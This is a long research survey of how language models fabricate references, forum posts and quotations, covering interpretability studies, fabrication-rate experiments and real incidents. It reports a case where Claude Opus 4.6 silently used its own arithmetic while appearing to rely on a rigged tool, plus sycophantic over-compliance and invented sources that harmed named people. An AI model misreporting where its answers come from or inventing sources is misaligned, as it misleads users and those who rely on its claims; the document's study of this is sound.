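Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that predict hallucinations in six open models. They sampled answers to trivia questions, labeled them right or wrong, and trained a classifier using as few neurons as possible. With fewer than 0.1% of each model's neurons, the classifier identified wrong answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

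The test closest to the case of a fabricated source used questions about things that don't exist, such as the manufacturer of an invented medicine. Accuracy was between 72% and 97% for five of the models. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 43%, lower than with random neurons. In one Mistral model, accuracy with random neurons was 81%, so that part of the test may have been easy.

Amplifying the selected neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues therefore link the neurons to over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of the truth. If they are right, asking a model for a source could itself make it more likely to invent one.

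In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models produce about 108,000 references from memory on 50 computer science topics. They checked the title, authors, venue, year and DOI (a permanent identifier) of each reference. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether a given field of a reference was wrong. They did this for the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On topics the probes had not seen, the AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, depending on the field. Errors in author names were the easiest to detect.

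The researchers passed finished references through the model again and ran the probes on those. The results show that an error is detectable while the model processes the wrong words, but not that it was detectable before the model wrote them.

A probe trained on one field was almost useless on the others, with an AUC of 0.46 to 0.59. Chen and colleagues infer that the model represents errors in different fields differently. This seems compatible with the general familiarity features in Gemma, because Ferrando and colleagues looked at whether a name in the question was familiar, while Chen and colleagues looked at whether the details in an answer were correct. A probe trained on titles might also fail on author names because the model represents titles and names differently, whether or not they are correct.

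To find the neurons involved, Chen and colleagues measured roughly how much each one contributed to its layer's output:

contribution = |a| · ‖w‖ / ‖y‖

- a is the neuron's activation.
- w is the set of weights through which the neuron affects the layer's output.
- y is the layer's total output.

They kept the neurons whose contribution was reliably associated with errors across 20 random subsamples of the data, which left between 30 (for DOIs) and 224 (for titles) out of about 1.77 million. The table shows how often each field was correct when they amplified that field's neurons fourfold or switched them off.

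| Field | Unchanged | Neurons amplified | Neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Amplification made every field worse, but the random control only switched neurons off, so it doesn't measure how much damage amplifying random neurons fourfold would do. The evidence that suppression helps is weaker still. Titles and authors improved by about six points, DOIs hardly changed, and years and venues got worse. Each condition covered at most 100 references, so six points is about six references.

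A wrong author or title doesn't always mean that the right one left no trace in the model. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave factual questions to open models with up to 14 billion weights. In a substantial share of the failures, they could detect the first token of the right answer in the middle layers, although the model went on to choose another token. The choice depends on a margin:

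margin = score of the right token − score of its strongest rival

When the researchers raised a model's support for the correct first token to the level typical of its successful answers, that token ranked first in most of the failed cases for most models, but most of the full answers were still wrong. A paper's title or author list is many tokens long, so correcting only the first token would probably not fix a reference either.

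### Translating activations into text

With probes and features, researchers can only answer questions they have thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues present a more open-ended tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One copy of a model describes an activation in a short text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

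In one of their cases, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and a graph of its features supported this. The number was right, but a user would have wrongly believed that it came from the tool. A chatbot could similarly search the web and then give a figure from memory, which would fit the unsupported claims that Amani and colleagues found in answers written with web search.

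The tool also invents details. Given a text about Korean historical records, it reported a reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty, which the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred across neighboring tokens. They treat the tool's descriptions as hypotheses to check by other methods. If the tool described a model as doubting its own citation, that description would need the same check.

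### Asking about a reference in fresh sessions

Researchers can also look for signs of familiarity from the outside, by questioning the model. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, had six models each produce 1,000 titles on computer science topics. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for its exact words found nothing. Four experts checked 100 of the titles by hand, and each agreed with at least 99 of the labels.

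The researchers then asked the model about each title in new sessions, where it could not see its earlier answer. They asked directly whether the work existed, repeated the question ten times and recorded the share of "yes" answers. They also asked indirectly, by having the model name the work's authors in three separate sessions and then estimate how far the lists overlapped. The idea comes from the way detectives interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. In one example, the model confirmed that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed but named different authors each time.

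For GPT-4, the indirect question detected invented titles with an AUC of 0.88, and the best direct question had an AUC of 0.89. The indirect question worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining both kinds of question gave the best results for every model, but neither kind worked well on the smallest models.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. In all three sessions, GPT-4 credited Hillier and Lieberman with "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", a title it had invented. They did write a book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. As with Karpathy, GPT-4 relied on a plausible association rather than knowledge of the work. The opposite error also occurs, when a model produces a real title but can't correctly name who wrote it.

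The share of invented titles ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for one Llama 2 model. These figures are for 2023 models, but the questioning method is still relevant. The SimpleQA remedy, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree, relies on the same idea. However, later results show a weakness in testing a reference by asking for its authors. When Chen and colleagues requested 15 references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got about 40% of titles right but only 13% of author lists. Some of the wrong lists may have had the right first author and invented coauthors. The indirect question would probably flag many real papers from such a model as invented. It should work best for famous papers, which models already tend to cite. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research showing that models' references skew toward highly cited papers even more than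 human authors' do.

### Matching an answer to the training text

None of these methods shows whether a source was in the training text. For a few models, anyone can check. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. For the largest of these models, the data come to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

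1. It finds the longest passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training data. An alphabetically sorted index makes this possible in seconds, much as a dictionary spares a reader from searching every page.
2. It keeps the most distinctive passages, which are usually long or contain rare words. For an answer of 450 tokens it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
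4. It merges overlapping passages and duplicate documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely they match the question and answer.

In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool found the same words in the training data, and the user could open the document and see its original web address. The tool can therefore identify a possible source that the model's weights don't record.

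A match to the full title of a thread would show that the title was in the training data and that the model could have learned it, but not that the model learned the claim from that thread. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. A document may contain the matching sentence in order to refute it.

Matches to fragments show even less. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces a short biography of Celine Dion to the training data in pieces, such as "Her career took off when she won the 1988". Each piece appears somewhere in the data, but perhaps no single page contains them all. An invented reference could match in the same way, with a real author's name from one document and a stock phrase from another. Matches also stop at periods, so the tool would usually split even a genuine reference into authors, year and title.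 The user would have to open the documents to see whether the parts occur together.

A model may have seen a source even if a search finds no match, because small changes in wording can prevent one. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but much worse on those longer than 15, because each new name interrupted the match. Paraphrasing a forum comment would probably cause the same problem.

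With OLMo's open data, researchers could also test directly whether models invent more details about singletons, which outsiders can't do for most commercial chatbots.

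## Controlled experiments: how often models invent references

Invented references are easiest to count when models cite academic papers. Public indexes list most papers by title and identifier, so researchers can look up every reference a model gives. Forum threads have no comparable index. In most controlled experiments, researchers therefore ask models for papers, and they usually check whether each paper exists, not whether it supports the claim it is cited for.

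The usual point of comparison is *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, by Walters and Wilder (2023). They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics from many disciplines, then tried to find all 636 works the models cited. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, by Naser (2026), reports that 55% of the works GPT-3.5 cited did not exist, compared with 18% for GPT-4. The fake citations often combined a real author's name with an invented title.

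Both models are now long out of date, and two experiments from the autumn of 2026 seem to disagree about how much has changed.

### Sixty-nine passages with a reference missing

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published biomedical papers in ten fields, including cardiology, oncology and public health. They replaced one reference in each passage with a placeholder. Each model received a passage and had to supply the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and either a DOI or an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The models could not search the web.

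In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was a published fake that the researchers had identified in earlier work. They wanted to see whether the same text would lead a model to fabricate a reference again. The other 19 passages had originally contained real references and served as controls.

The 26 models came from eight developers and were released between March 2023 and May 2026. The researchers ran them in April and July 2026, using two versions of the prompt, repeated runs and, where the model allowed it, two temperature settings. This gave 24,518 usable responses. The researchers counted results by response, and each response was supposed to contain one reference.

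To check a reference, a program searched for its title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It compared the title with each search result using a standard measure of similarity:

ratio = 2M/T

M is the number of characters that match and T is the total number of characters in both titles. A ratio of 0.90 or more made the result a candidate, so two titles of 100 characters each had to share 90. A person then reviewed every candidate to exclude different papers with similar titles. The responses fell into four groups:

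| Outcome | Meaning | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The title matches no indexed paper | 13,580 | 55.4% |
| Verifiable | The title is real and an identifier leads to the same paper | 7,581 | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title is real but no identifier leads to it | 2,948 | 12.0% |
| Declined | The model refused to supply a reference | 409 | 1.7% |

The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small Mistral model that produced no verifiable references. For the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. The pooled rate of 55.4% depends on which models the researchers included, so it does not describe chatbots in general.

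When the models made up references, they rarely repeated the fakes already in print. On the 50 passages that had originally contained a fake reference, the average similarity between a model's title and the published fake was only 0.34. This suggests that the models were producing new references, not repeating ones memorized from the papers that contained the fakes.

### Real papers with invented coauthors

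Verifiable references could still contain errors. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Most of the wrong lists gave the correct first author followed by invented coauthors. Chen and colleagues had also found that authors were by far the least accurate field in references from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

Part of this result depends on the scoring. Every listed name had to match the real author in that position by surname and first initial, but a list could stop early with "et al." without penalty. A model that gave one correct name and stopped would pass, while a model that gave five correct names and one wrong one would fail. The rule seems fair for a finished bibliography, because a reader could copy an invented coauthor, but it is less suitable for measuring how much a model remembers.

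Models that give verifiable references about equally often can differ widely in how often they name the authors correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 gave verifiable references in 77.6% of its responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76.6%, but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in only 28.7%. As a result, 54.6% of Opus's responses were correct in every field, the highest rate of any model, compared with 48.1% for GPT-5.5 and 19.9% for Sonnet. The rate across all 26 models was 14.9%, and 11 of them were below 10%.

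Topaz and colleagues did not judge whether the papers supported the passages. That would have required experts, since several papers may be acceptable for one statement. So even a reference whose details were all correct could have been a poor choice.

### Two fabrication rates for one model

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate partly because it declined 52.1% of the prompts. Out of every 1,000 responses, it refused 521 times, answered 479 times and fabricated 102 references. The two possible rates are:

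- 102/1,000 = 10.2% of all responses
- 102/479 = 21.3% of the responses that contained an answer

The first figure is the chance that someone who asks this model for a reference will receive a fake one. The second is the chance that a reference the model has supplied is fake, which is the figure an editor needs when checking a manuscript.

The choice of measure also changes the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated in 13.0% of its responses and declined fewer than 3% of the prompts, so its rate among answered prompts was at most 13.4%. It therefore did worse than Opus 4.8 across all responses but better among answered prompts. This doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 would cite more accurately on the same prompts, because the two models answered different sets. If Opus 4.8 had answered every prompt, its fabrication rate could have been anywhere from 10.2%, if all the extra answers had cited real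 papers, to 62.3%, if all of them had cited invented ones.

The other models rarely declined. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time, the rest declined less than 3% of the time, and most never did. The prompt called for a complete reference and offered no credit for admitting ignorance, much like the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

### A rerun of the 2023 prompts

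In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models to see which still held, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One was Walters and Wilder's finding that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a citation, though some other models still did.

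Queen and Zou classify the 2023 finding as "expired". For each finding, they fit a trend line to the size of the effect across models by release date. They count the finding as expired if the line's value on September 30, 2026, is no more than a fifth of the original effect. If the effect here is simply the share of citations that are fake, originally 55%, the finding could be classified as expired with a trend value as high as 11%. A finding can also expire while the effect remains strong in particular models.

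The newest large models seem to be well below that limit. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary published the next day under the same title, Turner (2026) puts the leading models in this test at or near zero.

Whether the fabrication rate is low or very low matters because a review contains several references. Walters and Wilder's reviews had about eight each. If errors were independent, a fabrication rate of 11% would put at least one fake reference in 61% of such reviews, compared with 8% of them at a rate of 1%.

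### Why the two results differ

The experiments differed in at least three ways that could explain the gap: the models' release dates, their sizes and the tasks they were given.

Release date probably explains some of the difference. The newest model Topaz and colleagues tested came out in May 2026, and GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 appear to be later generations than any in their study. Their data support this explanation, since the five models from 2026 fabricated less than the whole group did. But those five still fabricated at an average rate of 35.3%, which is far from "rarely". If release date were the only cause, the rate would have had to fall sharply within a few months.

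Size also has a clear effect. In every family for which Topaz and colleagues tested several sizes, the smallest model gave the fewest verifiable references:

| Developer | Smaller model | Verifiable | Larger model | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout | 2.2% | Llama 4 Maverick | 36.5% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 0.9% | Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 12.9% |

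These comparisons are descriptive, and models of different sizes may also differ in how their developers trained them. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a small network has less room to store the details of millions of papers. Results for GPT-6.1-Sol therefore don't apply to a small model running on a laptop.

But small models can't explain the whole disagreement. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, two of the strongest models in the experiment, each declined fewer than 3% of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate among models below that threshold, at 13.0%, so the other two must have fabricated in at least 13.0% of their responses.

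The remaining explanation is the task. A model writing a literature review can build it around famous papers that it learned well, but a model filling a gap in someone else's paragraph has to find a paper that fits. If the sentence before the gap concerns the side effects of one drug in patients with kidney disease, only a few papers would fit, and the model may not have learned any of them. The passages that had contained fake references could be harder still, because there may never have been a real paper that matched the sentence. The main text of the study does not give separate fabrication rates for the two kinds of passage, although adjusting for the mix made little difference to its conclusions.

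Three older results support this explanation indirectly. In 2023, 18% of GPT-4's citations in Walters and Wilder's literature reviews were fake, while Agrawal and colleagues found that 46.8% of the titles GPT-4 produced on computer science topics were invented. The model was nominally the same, so the difference must come from the topics, the prompts, the checking or the exact version. Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024) tested ChatGPT on economics in *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*. According to Naser's summary, the chatbot's references became less reliable as the prompts became more specialized. In the third, an experiment described below, Claude Sonnet did better when asked for a broad survey than when asked to support a single claim.

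The role of the task and the relative weight of the three causes are still inferences. Topaz and colleagues used only the passages, and Queen and Zou's citation test used only the literature reviews. Giving the same models both tasks, without a search tool, would settle much of the question. If any of Queen and Zou's models could search the web, that would be a fourth explanation.

Even if both results are right, they matter to different people. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* gives no rate for older models, but it includes a warning from Maxim Topaz that fake references in scientific papers have become more common since 2023. Topaz thinks this is probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

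### How the matching rule changes the rate

Naser's own experiment tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Mistral. Most are small or mid-sized, because Naser deliberately left out the largest models and those specialized in reasoning. The topics came from structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. The models produced 69,557 citations, and a program searched for each one in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

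The program gave each citation a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 · (0.6 · title + 0.2 · authors + 0.2 · year)

Each component runs from 0 to 1. The title component is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across them. If a model gets one word wrong in a ten-word title, the titles share nine of eleven distinct words, which gives 0.82. The reference then scores 89 if the authors and year are right, or 69 if the year is right but the authors are entirely wrong.

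Naser counted a citation as real if it scored at least 80 and as a hallucination otherwise. Hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When Naser lowered the threshold to 65, the range was 9.3% to 23.8%, and the share of hallucinated citations across all ten models fell from 41.7% to 17.4%.

The lower threshold probably gives a rate closer to the true fabrication rate. Naser used another model with web search to check 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, and it classified 71 as real. Most of the "hallucinations" under the stricter rule were therefore probably real papers cited with wrong details. Only 6% of all "hallucinations" under that rule scored below 30, the range in which Naser saw no resemblance to any indexed paper.

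Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, use a similar score but a different rule for the doubtful cases:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a is the overlap between the authors' surnames, y is the agreement of the years, and v is the similarity of the journals or conferences. A citation counts as existing if s is at least 0.85, as fabricated if s is below 0.60, and as "unresolved" if s is in between.

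The three methods can classify the same invented reference differently. Suppose a reference has the right title, year and journal but no identifier, and only the first of its five authors is correct. Topaz and colleagues would call it a partial match. Naser would give it at least 80 points and count it as real. Zhao and colleagues would give it at most 0.84 and leave it unresolved. Correct first authors with invented coauthors are common, so these differences make rates from different studies hard to compare, even if the studies use the same denominator.

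### An average that does not add up

In one prompt, Naser asked for "seminal" papers, meaning the most important and influential ones on a topic. In the other, Naser asked for papers on significant advances from 2020 to 2025. Both prompts required the model to list at least eight papers and cite only those it was confident existed. These instructions can conflict if the model is confident about fewer than eight.

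The ten models hallucinated citations 74.1% of the time when asked for recent papers and 55.0% of the time when asked for seminal papers. All ten did worse on recent papers, by between 12 percentage points (GPT-5-mini) and 24 (Llama 4 Scout).

The rates for the two kinds of request, 74.1% and 55.0%, can't come from the same set of citations as the rates for the individual models. Overall, 29,028 of the 69,557 citations (41.7%) failed the stricter test, but a weighted average of the two request rates can't be lower than 55.0%. The model rates must therefore include citations that belong to neither kind of request.

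The likely source is another part of the experiment, in which the models received a list of papers and had to pick the five most relevant. A model that copies a title from a list should nearly always get it right. The counts fit this explanation:

- There were 15,150 responses, or 1,515 per model.
- With 101 topics, two kinds of request and three repetitions, 606 of these were lists from memory.
- Another 303 were answers to prompts that did not ask for references, which leaves 606 for the supplied lists.
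- Eight papers from memory in each of 606 responses and five picks in each of another 606 would make 7,878 citations. GPT-4o-mini gave 7,824 and Mistral Small 3 gave 7,976.

This is a reconstruction from the published counts, and Naser does not discuss the discrepancy. If it is right, the rates for individual models understate how often they hallucinate from memory, at least under the stricter rule. The error would be largest for GPT-5-mini, because it gave only 3,555 citations and about 3,030 of them could have come from the supplied lists. Its 11.4% rate would then mostly reflect how accurately it copied from those lists.

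Naser's comparisons between generations of models need the same caution. The stricter rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but the newer model's citations probably included a much larger share of copied ones. Among Anthropic's small models, the rate rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which also did slightly worse at the lower threshold, so newer models are not always more accurate. The two Llama 4 models gave similar numbers of citations, which makes comparing them safer. The larger one had a rate of 33.5% and the smaller one 49.4%, which agrees with the effect of size that Topaz and colleagues found.

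### Recent papers and famous papers

The gap between recent and seminal papers is more reliable than the model rates, since both kinds of request relied on memory. It also fits the singleton theory, under which very recent papers are the references most likely to appear only once in the training data. Some may also have come out after the model's training ended.

Zhao and colleagues found that a stricter time limit had an even larger effect. They gave two commercial models and two smaller open ones 144 questions of the form "What evidence supports...", with 24 from each of six groups of disciplines. Each model had to write a paragraph with supporting references, without using a search tool. The researchers tested five versions of the instructions and checked 17,443 citations. The table shows the share they could confirm as existing.

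| Instructions | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five references, no other limits | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Only works from a set range of years | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| A survey with eight references | 47.5% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| No claims of access to training documents | 34.9% | 17.5% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| All three limits, eight references | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

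Every range of years ended in 2025, and the median length was five years. The models almost always kept to the range they were given, and at most 2.7% of the references in any group fell outside it. But they also gave permitted years to papers that the researchers could not confirm, so a user who checked only the dates would not have noticed the problem.

The limit may have been especially hard on older models. GPT-4o first came out in 2024, so papers from the end of the range may have been missing from its training data. The experiment is therefore a good test of how models respond to requests for recent work, but a poor test of how well they recall recent papers that were in their training data.

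Between 36% and 61% of the citations, depending on the model and the instructions, could not be classified as real or fabricated. The researchers checked 35 of these unresolved citations by hand and found 16 fabricated, 4 real and 15 still uncertain. Applying those proportions to Claude Sonnet under the basic instructions raises its estimated fabrication rate from 15.7% to about 37% and its share of existing references from 38.1% to about 43%. With the limit on years, its estimated fabrication rate is about 59%. The limit still increases fabrication after this correction, but the exact rates are uncertain because the hand-checked sample was small.

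Fabrication rates also depend on how widely known the topic is. Linardon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write about mental disorders. According to Naser's summary, about 6% of the citations on major depression were fabricated, compared with 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or minor flaws in one's appearance. Because the model and the general field stayed the same, this is better evidence for the effect of familiarity than a comparison between disciplines would be.

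Naser found a hallucination rate of 26.6% for artificial intelligence and 50.1% for structural engineering. Researchers in artificial intelligence publish much of their work free online, whereas structural engineers rely more on subscription journals. Naser suggests that models were therefore trained on more of the artificial intelligence literature, but did not examine any training data.

Most of the real references were to widely cited works. Median citation counts for confirmed references ranged from 359 to 1,133 across the ten models, while the typical count in these fields is between 50 and 100. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the highest medians and the lowest hallucination rates, while Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest medians and some of the highest hallucination rates.

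Models probably remember famous papers better, but Naser's figures could also have two other explanations. Models may choose famous papers more often because a prompt asks for important work. And if the supplied lists contained mainly well-known papers, the GPT-5 models would have high medians partly because they copied so much from those lists. To measure memory alone, researchers would have to name papers with different numbers of citations and ask the model for each paper's authors and year.

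### Demands that make invention more likely

The survey instructions in Zhao and colleagues' experiment affected strong and weak models differently. The share of Claude Sonnet's references that exist rose from 38.1% to 47.5%, even though the instructions required more references. The change for GPT-4o was too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen's share fell from 9.0% to 2.0%, and more than half of its references were clearly fabricated. A broad request may help a model that can correctly cite many papers in the area, because it can choose among them, and hurt a model that can correctly cite only one or two. But the survey instructions changed both the breadth of the request and the number of references, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

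The instruction not to claim access to training documents imitates rules that companies give to commercial writing assistants. It had little effect on how many of the references were real, but it made errors harder to detect. The models supplied fewer DOIs, and a missing DOI is less obviously wrong than a false one. Llama's share of references with a complete DOI fell by 11.4 percentage points.

Open models did far worse than closed ones in this experiment, but probably not because they were open. They had only 8 and 14 billion weights, and the closed models were presumably much larger. In Topaz and colleagues' experiment, the open model DeepSeek-R1 fabricated references 33.6% of the time, less often than 10 of the 15 closed models. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models did so 78.6% and 89.2% of the time. Naser found almost no difference between the averages for open and closed models.

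In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 complete academic-style texts with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, then checked the references automatically. Texts written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Texts written without such requirements more often contained unsupported claims about concepts than fabricated citations.

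The sample works out to only nine documents per system, and these products can often search the web, so the result may not apply directly to answers from memory. It does suggest a trade-off that counting fake references doesn't measure. If a user stops demanding citations, the fabrication rate may fall because the model makes the same doubtful statements without naming a source.

### Answers to prompts that ask for no references

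Naser concluded that models invent references only because users ask for them. The evidence is 3,030 answers to prompts that asked for an explanation of a topic but did not ask for references. A program searched these answers and found no citations.

However, the instructions in the paper's appendix prohibited the models from citing specific papers, authors or references, and the question itself repeated the prohibition. The result therefore shows that ten models followed a clear instruction, but not how often a model would volunteer a reference when the user hasn't mentioned references, which is the more common situation in ordinary use.

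The search was also narrow. To avoid false alarms, the program counted something as a citation only if it had at least two of three features:

1. an author's name and a year in a recognizable format
2. the name of a journal or conference
3. a DOI, or a volume and page number

The program would have missed the invented Reddit claim about the espresso machine because the claim names no author, journal or DOI. It would also have missed a sentence that credits a percentage to "a recent survey", or one that says a well-known researcher has shown something without naming the paper. A model could therefore have scored zero even if all 3,030 of its answers contained sources of this kind.

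## Small tests and user reports: invented threads, posts, links and quotations

No study seems to have measured how often chatbots invent forum threads or comments when they answer from memory. The closest measurement involves tweets that researchers had already given to the model. The other evidence is mainly individual reports, several from people who found their names on work they had never written.

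### Invented tweets in a test with 768 real ones

Deiner, Honcharov and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Enable Inductive Thematic Analysis*, gave three models 768 Twitter posts about vaccination and public figures. Each model had to identify five themes and illustrate them with posts from the set. Each did so twice and gave ten examples each time, and the researchers compared all 60 examples with the originals:

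| Model | Identical to a real post | Nearly identical | No similar post |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Instant | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 2 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

Two of the 60 examples, or 3.3%, were "phantom posts". With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 11%. The models are also long out of date, and they only had to copy from text they were given. A model that answers from memory has no text to copy, so its rate would probably be higher.

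Real posts could still be poor evidence. GPT-4 illustrated a theme about the danger to public health with two posts about which tennis player the writer now supported, and neither mentioned public health. This is in effect a misattributed claim, and a count of invented posts would not include it.

Studies of other kinds of supplied text disagree about how well chatbots quote. *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (2025) compared Microsoft's Copilot with human researchers on data from published studies, and over half of Copilot's quotations were altered or fabricated. A reply, *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), describes a step-by-step analysis of what appears to be one of the same datasets. That analysis produced 273 quotations, and all 21 that the author sampled appeared word for word in the data. A sample that small is compatible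 with an error rate of up to about 13%, which is still far below Copilot's.

The instructions may explain part of the difference. For *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials* (2026), researchers tested a prompt on 20 online comments from cancer patients. They asked Gemini and DeepSeek for "key quotes or phrases", which allowed paraphrases that the researchers couldn't easily check. They then rewrote the prompt to require exact words.

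### Articles that their supposed authors never wrote

In June 2025, Richard Murphy, a British professor of accounting practice, asked ChatGPT to find an old post on his blog, Tax Research UK, and to list ten others on the same theme, with a Harvard-style reference and web address for each. Some of the titles didn't sound like his. He checked three posts and found that none existed, although ChatGPT had given each a precise title, date and address. Murphy seems to have picked the three because he doubted them, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the list. He doesn't say which model he used or whether it could search the web.

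An earlier case did more harm. According to Marketplace Tech's *Don’t be surprised by AI chatbots creating fake citations* (2023), someone working on a research project asked ChatGPT for a list of legal scholars accused of sexual harassment. The list included a law professor and cited a March 2018 Washington Post article that does not exist. The newspaper later reported on the case. Marketplace Tech does not give the wording of the request or mention any follow-up question. The answer almost certainly came from memory, because early versions of ChatGPT could not search the web, according to RPI Libraries' *I can’t find the citations that ChatGPT gave me* (2025).

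InsideHook's *ChatGPT Has Been Making Up Fake Articles by “The Guardian”* (2023) reports that someone contacted a Guardian journalist about an article the journalist could not remember writing, on a subject the journalist had covered. The newspaper found no trace of the article because ChatGPT had made up the reference.

The references to Murphy and The Guardian combined a real author or publication and a suitable subject with an invented title. Walters and Wilder found the same combination in fake academic references. Such references are convincing enough that even a supposed author may have to check whether the work exists.

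### Quotations from pages that block chatbots

In 2024 Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, pasted the address of one of his own articles into ChatGPT and asked for a summary. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, describes GPT-4o's reply as entirely invented. ChatGPT had a browsing tool, but The Verge's settings blocked it from the site, so the model had only the address, whose words often reveal an article's subject. Willison does not mention anyone challenging the answer.

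A blocked page may also have led ChatGPT to invent quotations that got a journalist fired in 2026. vc.ru's *Ars Technica уволила журналиста за статью со сгенерированными цитатами разработчика* (a Russian report on the dismissal) recounts how the technology site Ars Technica published the quotations as excerpts from the developer Scott Shambaugh's blog, though he had never written them. The journalist, who was ill at the time, had copied them from a conversation with ChatGPT. Shambaugh suspects that his blog's protection against automated reading kept the chatbot out. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would fit Patel's experience.

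Editors do not reliably catch such quotations, since they can revise the surrounding text without checking the source. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth*, describes finding 26 quotations in his own book that did not hold up, though the book had been through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

### One comment among 689

The best documented case from an online discussion began in 2026, when Andrej Karpathy posted a proposal on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The blogger AverageAksel ranked the 689 comments it drew, and the next day asked three chatbot platforms what the top-ranked comment, by a user called SEO-Warlord, was about and why it was the best (*The Spud Test*, 2026).

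The real comment proposed a system of notes in which a model may add new notes but never change old ones. The three answers were as follows:

| Platform and model | Tools used | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Monica, GPT-5.5 | None, apparently | An invented argument about trust and spam |
| Mammoth AI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | Ten web searches | A real argument from an article by someone else |
| Galaxy.ai, GPT-5.5 Pro | Web search and computer code | The correct argument |

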